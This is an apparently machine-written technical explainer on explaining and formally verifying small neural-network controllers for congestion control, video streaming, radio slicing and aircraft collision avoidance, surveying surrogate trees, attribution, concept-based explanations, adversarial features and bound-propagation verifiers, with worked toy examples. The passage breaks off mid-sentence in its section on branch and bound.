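# Explainable deep learning with verifiable proofs and adversarial feature detection for safety-critical networked systems

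## What networked systems ask of a deep network

A networked system is a set of machines that share a limited resource, such as a communication link, a band of radio spectrum or a stretch of airspace, and must keep adjusting to one another while they run. Engineers long wrote the rules for these adjustments by hand. Since the late 2010s, researchers have also trained deep neural networks to set sending rates on the internet, choose the quality of streamed video, divide up the capacity of a mobile base station and, in prototypes, advise aircraft how to avoid each other. As long as the system runs, the neural network acts as a controller, repeatedly reading measurements of the system and outputting an action.

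Deep-network controllers often outperform the hand-written rules they replace. But nobody can tell how a controller will behave by inspecting its trained weights, and this is a large part of why operators hesitate to deploy them. Some researchers respond by explaining individual decisions in terms of the measurements behind them. Others prove that a controller meets a stated requirement on every input in some range, or build detectors for measurements that an attacker has altered.

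### From measurements to an action

A deep network does simple arithmetic in layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant, and passes the result through a fixed function. This function is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns max(0, x), so positive numbers pass through unchanged and negative ones become zero. A unit is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. The final layer typically computes only a weighted sum, so the whole network amounts to one long formula. Anyone with the file can look up every weight, but in *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) called manual reasoning about large networks impossible.

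Training sets the network's weights, and the usual method for controllers is reinforcement learning, in which the network interacts with the system or a simulation of it. At each step the network receives the current measurements, outputs an action, and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make actions with good consequences more likely. It tries to maximise the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the next reward, r₁ is the one after, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

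Later rewards matter a good deal in congestion control, because sending too fast now fills a buffer and loses packets moments later. Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2018) trained the same controller with different discount factors in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*. Training with γ = 0 never produced a useful controller, while γ = 0.5 eventually did and γ = 0.99 did so fastest.

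Reinforcement learning needs no list of correct answers, which makes it attractive but also makes the result hard to check. An image classifier can be tested against thousands of labelled pictures, but a controller comes with only a reward formula. As Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) point out in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, no ground truth exists for the best action in a given state. Checking is easier because operators commonly freeze the weights in deployment and take the highest-scoring action every time, so the same measurements always give the same action.

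### Aurora, Pensieve and CMARS

Three controllers appear often in this research. Aurora, developed by Jay and colleagues, handles congestion control, which means deciding how fast a computer should send data over a link without knowing the link's capacity or who else is using it. The Linux default, TCP CUBIC, cuts its rate after any lost packet. This is a mistake on a link that drops packets at random regardless of load. Jay and colleagues found that on a 30-megabit link with 1% random loss, CUBIC left much of the capacity idle, while a trained controller kept the link busy.

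Aurora divides time into short intervals and computes three statistics for each:

- the latency gradient, which is how fast delay is rising or falling;
- the latency ratio, which is the current average delay divided by the lowest average so far;
- the sending ratio, which is packets sent divided by packets that the receiver acknowledged.

According to *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the network is in excellent condition when the gradient is near zero and both ratios are near one, and Aurora should slow down when latency is high and loss is heavy. Aurora outputs a single number a. If a is positive, the sender multiplies its rate by 1 + 0.025a; if a is negative, it divides by 1 − 0.025a. The designers define good behaviour entirely through the reward, which is 10 × throughput − 1000 × latency − 2000 × loss, with throughput in packets per second, latency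 in seconds and loss as a fraction. An extra tenth of a second of latency therefore lowers the reward as much as a drop of ten packets per second in throughput or a rise of five percentage points in loss.

Jay and colleagues trained Aurora in simulation on links of 1.2 to 6 megabits per second, and it could then fill links of 1 to 128 megabits per second. It did badly on links with a delay of 1 millisecond. The test equipment processed real packets, which added about a millisecond of noise that was absent from the simulator. *Fair-Aurora* (2026) reports that Aurora uses 93% of a link whose capacity varies, nearly 30 percentage points more than CUBIC. It also notes that the classical rules are provably stable and fair under idealised conditions. A trained controller has no such guarantee unless someone proves it separately.

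A streaming player downloads a video in chunks of about four seconds and must choose a bitrate for each one. The standard test video offers six bitrates between 300 and 4,300 kilobits per second. If the player chooses too high a bitrate, the playback buffer runs dry and the picture freezes. *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve* (Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh, 2017) trains a neural network to choose the bitrate based on recent throughput and download times, the buffer level, the last bitrate, the available sizes for the next chunk and the number of chunks left. The reward is picture quality minus penalties for each second of freezing and each jump in quality. In the simplest version, quality is the bitrate in megabits per second, and each second of freezing subtracts 4.3, the quality score of one chunk at the top bitrate. The simulator can reproduce 100 hours of video downloads in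 ten minutes. In tests on recorded network traces and live connections, Pensieve raised average viewing quality by 12 to 25% over the best earlier method.

The last of the three, CMARS, allocates radio capacity. A mobile operator can divide a base station into slices, each serving one customer or kind of use under a service-level agreement that fixes, say, a maximum delay. Each slice should meet its agreement with as little capacity as possible, and all the slices draw on one limited budget (Wang, Choi and Chen, 2026, *CoSlice*). CMARS, described in *Flexible RAN Slicing in Open RAN with Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zangooei, Golkarifard and colleagues), gives each slice its own agent. Every 50 milliseconds, the agents take turns, in shuffled order, allocating resource blocks (the unit of radio capacity) to their slices from whatever remains. Each agent receives the state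 of its own slice and summary figures for the others. Training measures agreement violations separately from capacity use and sets a limit on them, so the algorithm cannot simply accept more violations to save capacity. In simulations with many slices, CMARS violated half as many agreements as the best earlier method but used 9% more capacity.

The versions that Zangooei, Weil and colleagues later examined had these dimensions:

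| Controller | What it sets | Inputs | Outputs | Hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | change in sending rate | 9 | 1 | three of 128 units |
| Pensieve | bitrate of the next chunk | 25 | 6 | six parallel blocks of 64 or 128 units, then one more of the same size |
| CMARS | resource blocks for one slice | 19 | 15 or 30 | two or three of 32 units |

### Why these networks stay small

These networks are tiny by the standards of deep learning. The smaller Pensieve has about 27,000 adjustable weights. In *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) collected the sizes of thirteen networks for computer systems and found 48 units in the original Aurora, 384 in Pensieve, 20 in a scheduler for computing clusters, and around 1,500 in the largest with a fixed size. They presume that the networks can be small because experts have already done much of the work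 of designing informative inputs. A vision network needs many layers to extract useful information from raw pixels, whereas Aurora receives a latency ratio, which is already meaningful to a network engineer. Jay and colleagues chose ratios because a delay in milliseconds varies from link to link for reasons unrelated to congestion.

Mao and colleagues, by contrast, call Pensieve's inputs raw observations and count it as an advantage of neural networks that nobody has to handcraft features. The disagreement is mostly about wording, because throughput samples are raw compared with a latency ratio but highly processed compared with a recording of every packet. In either case, a person chose the short list of numbers that is the network's only input.

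The number of possible actions is small too, because each extra action increases the data needed for training. This matters for proof because the difficulty of proving things about a network can grow exponentially with its number of units. The original Aurora uses a smooth activation function, the hyperbolic tangent, but most proof tools are designed for ReLUs. Both Eliyahu and colleagues and Zangooei, Weil and colleagues therefore worked on retrained ReLU versions with similar performance. Their proofs hold for those versions but not necessarily for the original.

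### Why this action, is it always safe, and is the input genuine?

Suppose Aurora halves a sender's rate over a few seconds and customers complain. The operator wants to know whether the neural network made those cuts because of rising delay, lost packets, or some combination of readings that no engineer would have thought relevant. An explanation accounts for one decision after the fact, and it is useful only if it reflects what the neural network actually computed.

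The operator also wants to know whether the controller will always behave correctly. As Eliyahu and colleagues put it, tests can expose flaws but cannot establish their absence, and network conditions drift away from those covered in training. A proof needs a precise requirement, called a property, of the form "for every input in this region, the output stays in that region". One property for Aurora might be that the rate never rises when at least half the packets go missing and delay stays flat. A program called a verifier then searches for a proof of the property or a counterexample, an input for which the property fails.

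The measurements may also not be genuine. Aurora's statistics all come from acknowledgements that travel back across a network other people can interfere with. Someone who delays or drops a few packets changes the controller's inputs without touching the controller. The problem is worse for an intrusion detector, a deep network that labels traffic as ordinary or hostile, because the attacker writes the traffic it measures. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the deep network gives a wrong output.

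The related phrase "adversarial feature" has two senses that are easily confused. It can mean a measurement in a particular input that an attacker has already altered, such as a false latency reading. A detector has to catch this while the system is running, before the resulting action takes effect. The phrase can also mean a measurement that an attacker could alter to change the output, whether or not anyone ever has. This is a property of the network itself, so an analyst can establish it before deployment. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues found a weakness of this second kind in CMARS, where shifting the inputs by a thousandth of their range changed one allocation from 3 resource blocks to 29.

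The terms "altered feature" and "exploitable feature" distinguish the two, which need different remedies. Retraining may make a feature less exploitable, but it does not help detect a reading that has already been forged.

### Service quality and human life

When Aurora, Pensieve or CMARS fails, a download slows, a film freezes or an operator breaches a contract. A breach could be more serious if the network slice carries something urgent. But most of the networking controllers that researchers have studied affect the quality of a service, and calling them safety-critical would be an exaggeration. Life-critical examples in the literature usually involve aircraft.

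ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes seven numbers as input: the distance, bearing and relative heading of another aircraft (the intruder), the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. From these it selects one of five horizontal advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) warns that a wrong advisory from this family of systems could send the aircraft toward the intruder.

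The system stores its logic in large lookup tables, which engineers computed offline, rather than in a neural network. The tables need over 2 gigabytes, which was too much for existing avionics, so *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) proposed approximating them with neural networks. The resulting design, which *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) puts at about 3 megabytes, uses 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine ranges of time to loss of separation. Each network has five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLU units in six layers. Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on an early prototype of these networks, and the set has been a standard benchmark ever since.

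The 2018 paper reported that in simulation the networks performed as well as the original table. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the 45 networks with the tables state by state. The networks matched the tables in 92 to 99% of the states where the correct output was clear of conflict, but in only 57 to 70% of those where it was a turn. Both findings can be true, since a weak left in place of a strong left counts as a mismatch but may still keep the aircraft apart. However, the errors are concentrated in the states where they matter most, which a single average would hide. Boniol and colleagues also compressed the tables exactly without a network, which weakens the original case for using one. Because the ACAS Xu networks are a research prototype, proofs about them are valuable mainly as a trial of the methods.

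### A controller small enough to check by hand

Even the smallest of these networks has too many weights to follow on paper. A toy version of congestion control does not. Let x₁ be the share of packets that the receiver acknowledged in the last interval (Aurora's sending ratio turned upside down), and let x₂ be the growth in latency, scaled so that both numbers run from 0 to 1. The change in sending rate is

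y = 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1),

and a negative y cuts the rate. The network has two inputs, one hidden layer of two ReLU units, and one output.

In an interval when 90% of packets got through and latency grew a little, the inputs might be x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.2. The first unit receives 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and the second receives 0.9 + 0.2 − 1 = 0.1. Both values are positive, so both units are active, and y = 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3. The controller therefore raises the rate. Under Aurora's scaling rule, the increase would be 3.25%.

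When conditions worsen to x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.8, the first unit receives −0.3 and returns zero, the second receives 0.3, and y = −0.3, so the controller correctly cuts the rate. At x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.7, the units receive −0.5 and −0.1, so both are inactive and y = 0. The controller leaves the rate unchanged even though four in five packets are lost and latency is climbing fast.

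## Explaining a controller's decisions without proof

Nobody can follow a deep network's full calculation, so explanation methods offer something shorter, such as a ranking of the inputs, a decision tree or a forecast of each action's consequences. Most train a surrogate, a simpler, readable model that imitates the network.

The usual measure of a surrogate is its fidelity, which in its simplest form is the share of test inputs on which it gives the same output as the network. Fidelity is measured on samples, so even a perfect score doesn't guarantee that the surrogate matches the network on other inputs. Sufficient explanations, which come with a proof, require much more demanding methods.

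### Ranking the inputs

Feature attribution scores each input by its influence on one decision. LIME, a widely used method, runs the network on many slightly changed copies of the input, fits a weighted sum of the inputs to the results, and gives the weights as the explanation.

The toy congestion controller shows what such weights can reveal. At x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.2 both units are active, so near that point the formula is y = x₁ − 3x₂ + 1. LIME would find weights of 1 and −3, meaning that latency growth counts three times as much as the share of acknowledged packets, and in the opposite direction. At x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.8 only the second unit is active, and the formula becomes y = 1 − x₁ − x₂. Both weights are now −1, which exposes a real fault, because the controller would cut harder if more packets got through. At x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.7 both units are inactive and both weights are zero,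 provided that LIME changes each input by less than 0.05. These weights tell an engineer that the controller is not responding to its readings, but not how far conditions must move before it does.

Real controllers have more inputs, many of them the same measurement at successive moments, which can make the ranking uninformative. *CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2023) examined two moments in a video stream with similar histories. The controller chose a medium bitrate at one and a high bitrate at the other. LIME ranked recent download times, chunk sizes and the buffer level at the top in both cases, and did the same for the bitrate that the controller had rejected. The ranking may well have been accurate, but the operator could not learn from it why the two decisions differed.

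### Copying the controller into a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on the inputs that ends in an action. *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents Metis, a tool that converts a trained controller into a decision tree in three main steps. Metis uses trees partly because engineers already write many of their own control rules in this form.

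1. Metis records the states that the network meets and the actions it takes. A tree trained on these records makes small mistakes, which lead to states that the network alone would not have reached. The network takes over from there, and Metis adds its actions to the records and trains the tree again.
2. Metis resamples the records so that states where a mistake is costly appear more often. The weight of a state s is V(s) − min Q(s, a), where V(s) is the total reward the network can expect from s and Q(s, a) is the total if it first takes action a. The difference is therefore the cost of the worst possible action. A huge chunk requested with a nearly empty buffer freezes the picture, whereas a slightly large one with a comfortable buffer does little harm.
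3. Metis prunes branches that add little accuracy for their size. A tree for Pensieve can grow to about 1,000 end points, and Meng and colleagues cut it to 200.

The whole conversion takes less than 40 seconds. The Pensieve tree chose the same bitrate as the network 84.3% of the time. For AuTO, a controller that schedules traffic in data centres, the tree matched the network 93.6% of the time. Yet the Pensieve tree lost less than 0.6% in average viewing quality, and the AuTO tree lost less than 2% in performance. These losses are small enough for the trees to replace the networks, which cuts AuTO's decision time to about a twenty-seventh. But if an operator uses the Pensieve tree to explain the network, almost one explanation in six will give reasons for a decision that the network did not make.

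Meng and colleagues also fitted LIME to clusters of similar inputs. The trees mispredicted less often than LIME and a second regression method, by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7. LIME is meant to explain single decisions, so this was not its intended use.

Meng and colleagues did learn something about the controller from the Pensieve tree. The tree's first tests are on the bitrate of the last chunk, which earlier hand-written rules had not put first. They moved that input closer to the network's output layer and retrained, and viewing quality rose by 5.1%. They also found that Pensieve hardly ever chose two of its six bitrates, 1,200 and 2,850 kilobits per second. On a steady link of 3,000 kilobits per second, the best choice is always 2,850, but Pensieve chose it only 0.4% of the time and switched between 1,850 and 4,300. Counting the network's choices is enough to reveal this fault, and the tree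 copied it. However, the tree was easier to repair. They repeated the neglected bitrates in its training data until each made up about 1%, and the new tree beat the original network by about 1% on average.

### Traffic classifiers that learned the wrong thing

The most striking results from surrogate trees concern network traffic classifiers. In *AI/ML for Network Security*, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) introduced Trustee, a tool that takes any trained model and a dataset and returns a small tree.

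Trustee draws a random sample of the data, typically 30%, and trains a tree on part of it, using the model's labels. It tests the tree on the rest, adds the cases the tree got wrong to the data with the model's labels, and repeats this about 50 times. It keeps the tree with the highest fidelity and prunes it to the branches that handle the most samples, perhaps the top ten. Since a random sample can produce a misleading tree, Trustee runs the entire procedure about ten times and returns the tree that agrees best with the others. For classifiers, it measures fidelity by the F1 score, which combines the share of positive labels that are right with the share of real positives found, and has a maximum of 1.

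Jacobs and colleagues examined several models, including a deep network that distinguishes VPN traffic (traffic inside an encrypted tunnel) from ordinary traffic. It reads the first 784 bytes of a session, and its published precision and recall were at least 99.9%. Trustee reduced it to a tree with three tests, each on a single byte, and a fidelity of 1.00. Three tests were enough because the recordings differed in format. Every ordinary session began with an Ethernet header, but about 90% of the VPN sessions had none, so their later bytes sat in different positions. Byte 49 held a protocol number in the VPN sessions and part of a network card's address in the ordinary ones. The tree relied mostly on this difference, which has nothing to do with encryption.

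Jacobs and colleagues then tested the explanation by overwriting the three bytes in the VPN sessions with values typical of ordinary traffic. If the tree described the neural network correctly, the network would now mislabel all of these sessions.

| Bytes overwritten | The network's F1 score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

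Changing the three bytes had no effect because the network had other accidental cues in the same headers. Its performance collapsed only when the researchers overwrote the first 128 bytes, less than a fifth of the input. The tree had perfect fidelity and led the researchers to the right suspicion, but it misidentified the bytes the network used.

Other cases came from CIC-IDS-2017, a popular public dataset of staged attacks. One attack, Heartbleed, tricks a server into returning private contents of its memory. A random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) detected it perfectly. Trustee's tree separated Heartbleed by the size of the server's largest reply, and when Jacobs and colleagues removed that feature, the total time between replies worked almost as well. In the recording, the attacker had never closed the connection between requests, which inflated both numbers. When the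 researchers generated 1,000 new attacks with the same tool but closed the connection after each one, the random forest detected none of them.

Another model, nPrintML, reads 4,480 individual bits from packet headers and had an F1 score of 0.999. Its tree relied on the time-to-live field, a counter that every router on the path lowers by one. The attacking machines had been outside the test network and the harmless ones inside, so the counter's value distinguished them. Jacobs and colleagues deleted these bits and retrained the model, then repeated this with other prominent fields until only one header field remained, and the score was still 0.990. On traffic from their own university's network, the original model's average score was 0.282, and it recognised none of the 1,344 denial-of-service flows. It had learned to identify port scans by the absence of a second packet, but most scans on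 the campus network had one.

The researchers found a similar weakness in Kitsune, a set of neural networks that scores how unusual traffic is. Judging by its tree, Kitsune seemed to detect the Mirai botnet mainly by packet volume. When they spaced the attack packets further apart, the scores fell into the range for harmless traffic.

The published accuracy figures were reproducible, but they measured less than readers would assume. Researchers usually split one recording into a training part and a test part, and both parts contain the same accidental cues. A score of 99.9% then shows only that the model can recognise that recording. Jacobs and colleagues found or suspected such problems in all seven models they examined, though they caution that these were among the few with public code and data and do not represent the field. Poor performance on new traffic is not the only danger, because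 an attacker who knows the accidental cues can imitate them.

*In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) used the trees to guide the collection of better data. It reports that the first round of data again produced a time-to-live shortcut, because nearly all the machines that generated harmless traffic had the same value. A second round removed this shortcut, but the models then relied on the initial window size of the replies. After a third round, the trees contained no obvious shortcut. In each of the first two rounds, trees from different models began with the same tests, which suggests that the fault was in the data and not in any one model. LIME and SHAP, another attribution method, gave results consistent with the first shortcut but could not show whether the models depended on it.

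### Forecasting what each action leads to

A traffic classifier's label has no effect on the next packet, but a controller's action changes the conditions it will meet later. CrystalBox, the tool that Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska designed after their experience with LIME, explains an action by its expected consequences. It takes a state s and a possible action a, and splits the expected future reward into the parts of the reward formula:

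Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

For Aurora, for example, the parts are throughput, latency and loss. Each is a discounted sum over the future, assuming the controller makes all later decisions.

Nobody can calculate these sums exactly, because they depend on future network conditions. CrystalBox runs the controller in a simulator that replays recorded conditions, sometimes after an exploratory first action, and adds up each part of the reward. It then trains a second network to predict the sums, leaving the controller unchanged. For the two video moments that LIME could not distinguish, this network predicted a large freezing penalty for the high bitrate in one and none in the other, which explains the different choices in terms an operator would use.

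Patel and colleagues define fidelity here as the distance between the predicted and actual sums on recordings kept out of training. A good score means that the forecast is accurate, but not that the controller chose the action because of the predicted outcome. Training pushes a controller towards actions with high reward, but the network may recognise those actions by an accidental cue, as the VPN classifier did, and the forecast would look just as sensible.

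### Explaining through named conditions

Decision trees become hard to read when the controller is complicated. Patel, Han and colleagues (2025) applied Trustee to Gelato, a recent video controller, and got a tree with 195 tests. The pruned version still had 61, and the path to a single decision had seven conditions on buffer levels and chunk sizes at different moments. Their own tool, Agua, explains decisions through concepts such as "volatile network conditions" or "rapidly depleting buffer".

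A language model first proposes concepts from survey papers, and an engineer edits the list. Aurora has eight and Gelato has sixteen. The language model then describes each recorded input in words, and a second model scores how closely the description matches each concept: low, medium or high. Agua uses these scores to train a surrogate of the form

f′(x) = Wᵀδ(h(x)) + b.

Here h(x) is the controller's internal representation of the input x, δ estimates the level of each concept from h(x), and the weights W and constants b turn those levels into an output. The explanation lists how much each concept contributed to the output. The language model is not used after training, so its occasional errors affect an explanation only through the training data.

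| System | Fidelity of Trustee's full tree | Fidelity of Trustee's pruned tree | Fidelity of Agua |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gelato (video) | 0.946 | 0.949 | 0.983 |
| Aurora (congestion control) | 0.215 | 0.235 | 0.936 |
| LUCID (attack detection) | 0.991 | 0.977 | 1.000 |

The fidelity gap between Agua and Trustee on Aurora is very large, but the comparison somewhat favors Agua. Trustee's tree works from the raw inputs, while Agua's surrogate starts from h(x), which the controller's layers have already computed. Some of Agua's fidelity therefore comes from those layers and would remain if the concepts had different names.

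Agua did help find a fault in Aurora, whose throughput swung up and down on a stable link. The explanations repeatedly gave "rapidly increasing latency" as the reason for the cuts, and Patel and colleagues concluded that the controller had too little context to judge latency. They added average latency as an input, lengthened the history from 10 intervals to 15, and adjusted two training settings. The new controller held steady near the capacity of the link. Because they changed several things at once, the result does not show that the diagnosis was correct. They also made the diagnosis themselves, and a tool's designers are not typical users. Careful user studies with network operators, which Jacobs and colleagues had earlier called for, would be a stricter test.

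*Measuring Concept Completeness for Explainability in AI-Driven Network Functions* (Niedermayer, Monschein and Waldhorst, 2026) examines how much of a model's internal representation Agua's concepts cover. The researchers treated each concept as a direction in the space of representations and measured how much of the variation among 5,000 inputs lay along those directions. The share was 13% for video and attack detection and 9% for congestion control. When they kept only the directions with the most variation, they rated the concepts "substantially" complete for congestion control and "moderately" complete for the other two.

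The low figures are more informative than the ratings, because eight directions chosen at random will normally span any space of eight dimensions, so eight meaningless concepts could get about the same rating. Even the low figures are hard to interpret, because Niedermayer and colleagues may have measured the text descriptions instead of the controllers' own layers. The space had 3,096 dimensions for all three systems, far more than the number of units in Aurora.

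Two tools for mobile networks describe a controller's behaviour over many decisions. *EXPLORA* (2023) builds a graph that links each action of the radio controller to the associated input states, so an engineer can look up the conditions associated with a given allocation. It is light enough to run alongside the controller, and its designers tested it on Colosseum, a large emulator of wireless networks. *SymbXRL* (2026) replaces the graph with symbolic descriptions of states and actions. An operator can also state an intent in the same symbols and steer the controller towards it. The paper reports that this steering improves performance, which is some evidence that the descriptions reflect how the controller actually behaves. However, descriptions that are useful for steering can still omit conditions that the controller has rarely met.

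### Where a faithful surrogate fails

Rare conditions are a problem for every surrogate, as the toy controller shows. In 990 intervals of a hypothetical 1,000-interval log, at least 90% of packets got through, and latency growth x₂ was either at most 0.6 or at least 0.7. In the other ten, the link had collapsed, with x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.7. One possible surrogate is a tree with a single test, which raises the rate if x₂ is below 0.65 and cuts it otherwise.

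The tree matches the direction of the controller's action in all 990 ordinary intervals, so its fidelity is 99%. In the ten collapses, the tree predicts a rate cut, but the controller leaves the rate unchanged. An engineer who trusted the tree would believe that the controller always cuts the rate when latency climbs fast. The tree is wrong only in the intervals where a mistake does the most damage, and it makes the controller look safer than it is.

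Common practice makes this outcome likely. Training rewards a surrogate for agreeing with the controller on frequent cases, and Trustee's pruning deliberately removes the branches that handle the fewest samples. Metis gives extra weight to states where mistakes have serious consequences, which helps, but only for states in the records. A larger log may not help much with a fault like the one in CMARS, where a tiny shift in the inputs transformed the allocation. Patel and colleagues accept that such methods offer no exact guarantees and that, when several routes lead to the same output, the explanation may describe one that the network did not take.

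Even so, these methods can find faults that a proof would miss. A verifier checks only the properties it is given, and nobody would have thought to write one about byte 49 or the time-to-live field before seeing them in a tree. Surrogates also take little enough computation to rebuild after every round of training.

Explanations can also suggest what to prove. *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2023) trained a decision tree to recognise when Aurora cuts its rate even though latency and loss are low. Two thresholds in the tree, 1.2 and 1.195, marked the boundary between good and bad conditions, and an engineer could use numbers like these to define the input region of a property. A smaller tree is easier to read but can be less accurate. In one of the paper's experiments, the full eight-level tree was 99.92% accurate, while the three levels that the researchers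 inspected by hand were 94.8% accurate.

A suggested property can be useful even when it is false. The single test in the toy tree becomes the property "whenever x₂ is at least 0.65, y is negative". The input x₁ = 0.2, x₂ = 0.7 is a counterexample, and it exposes the flaw that the tree did not show.

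## How a verifier proves a property of a network

A single input refuted the property that the toy tree suggested. To prove a property, a verifier has to cover infinitely many inputs, so it calculates with whole regions of inputs at once.

### From a requirement to a query

*Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) calls a property's input region the precondition and its requirement on the output the postcondition. The verifier looks for a counterexample, which is an input in that region whose output violates the requirement. The property holds if no counterexample exists. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it once.

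For the toy congestion controller, let P contain every case in which at least half of the packets got through and latency growth was at most 0.5. Then x₁ lies between 0.5 and 1, and x₂ lies between 0 and 0.5. The controller must not cut the rate in these fairly good conditions, so the requirement is y ≥ 0. The query is whether any point in this square gives a negative y.

Singh and colleagues distinguish local properties, which cover inputs near one sample, from global ones, which do not depend on a sample. Global properties give stronger guarantees, but they are hard to write for images because a single pixel has no clear meaning. Most image benchmarks therefore test a local property, such as whether the label stays the same after any small change to one picture's pixels. But for a network controller, an engineer can directly describe a region of inputs, such as all those in which at least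 half of the packets got through.

Many controllers compute a score for each action and choose the action with the highest, so the requirement has to compare scores. Bounding each score separately may not show which is higher, because the ranges can overlap. *Advancing Neural Network Verification Through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli, 2025) gives the example of a road-sign recogniser whose score for "stop" can range from 1 to 3 while its score for "yield" can range from 2 to 4. Verifiers usually bound the difference between two scores instead, which is more precise. If that fails, Marzari and colleagues suggest proving the weaker property that the answer always belongs to an acceptable group, such as signs that require caution. Similarly, an aircraft engineer could try to prove that a network always advises a left turn, whether weak or strong.

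### Why the query is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues, who built the verifier Reluplex, proved in 2017 that this query is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

Verification is difficult because the units' states can combine in so many ways. If each unit is fixed as active or inactive, the network reduces to a weighted sum of its inputs, and finding the lowest y is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. But n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. The toy network has four, and an ACAS Xu network with 300 units could have about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

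To show that no shortcut works for every network, one can encode a famous logic puzzle, 3-SAT, as a verification query. The puzzle gives a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c" and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. Let each input lie between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and build a network as follows:

- For the clause above, include the unit ReLU(c − a − b). When the inputs are all 0 or 1, it outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 otherwise.
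- For each input x, include ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), which is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1.
- Let one output add up the clause terms and a second output add up the terms for the inputs.

Some input makes both of the network's outputs zero exactly when the 3-SAT puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, along with all the scheduling and routing problems shown to be equivalent to 3-SAT.

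This result concerns the worst case. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a benchmark of 100 random puzzles encoded in much this way, with up to 100 variables each. Three of the seven tools settled all 100, while another settled only 18. In practice, a verifier's success depends largely on how many of the 2ⁿ combinations it can avoid examining.

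A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it settles every query given enough time. Many fast methods are sound but incomplete, so they sometimes return "unknown".

### Interval bounds

The simplest sound method replaces each number in the network with a range. In the toy network, x₁ − x₂ ranges from 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 to 1 − 0 = 1, so the first unit outputs between 0 and 1. The second unit's input, x₁ + x₂ − 1, ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, and the ReLU turns this into an output between 0 and 0.5. These ranges allow y to be as low as 2 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5.

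This lower bound is not a counterexample, because it combines two unit values that no input can produce together. The first unit is 0 only when x₁ = 0.5, and the second is 0.5 only when x₁ = 1. Interval arithmetic ignores that the two units share their inputs, so the verifier has to return "unknown". The error tends to grow in deeper networks, because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide. However, the calculation takes little more work than running the network a few times.

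### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps track of the shared inputs by carrying formulas through the network instead of ranges. The only obstacle is the bend in the ReLU at zero. If a unit's input cannot change sign within P, the unit is stable, and the verifier can replace it exactly with its input or with zero. The first toy unit is stable because its input is never negative in P, while the second is unstable because its input can change sign.

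Suppose an unstable unit has input z, output h, and an input range from l (negative) to u (positive). Two straight lines enclose the ReLU:

a·z ≤ h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where a can be any number from 0 to 1. For the second toy unit, l = −0.5 and u = 0.5, so the upper line is 0.5z + 0.25. The formula for y subtracts this unit's output, so a lower bound on y needs the upper line:

y ≥ 2(x₁ − x₂) − 0.5(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 0.25 = 1.5x₁ − 2.5x₂ + 0.25.

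The right-hand side is lowest when x₁ is as small and x₂ as large as possible. At x₁ = x₂ = 0.5 it equals 0.75 − 1.25 + 0.25 = −0.25. This bound is half as far below zero as the interval bound, but it still does not prove the property.

CROWN is a widely used method of this kind. It works backwards from the output, replacing each unstable unit with its upper or lower line according to the sign of the unit's weight, until only the inputs remain. It can get the l and u it needs for each of these units by applying the same procedure to the earlier layers.

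An optimised version, α-CROWN, chooses the slopes a of the lower lines. To see why they matter, enlarge P so that x₁ can be anything from 0 to 1. Both units are now unstable, and the relaxation gives

y ≥ 2a(x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂)/3.

The lowest value is about −1.17 with a = 1, which is worse than the −0.5 that intervals give for the same region. It rises to −0.5 with a = 0 and to −0.33 with the best slope, a = 1/6. α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting them in the direction that raises the bound. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping the search early may leave the bound looser but still sound. The true minimum on this larger region is 0, but even the best slope gives a bound too loose to settle the query.

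### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose, branch and bound divides the query into smaller ones and computes new bounds for each. One way to divide it is by the state of an unstable unit. In the original square, the second toy unit gives two cases:

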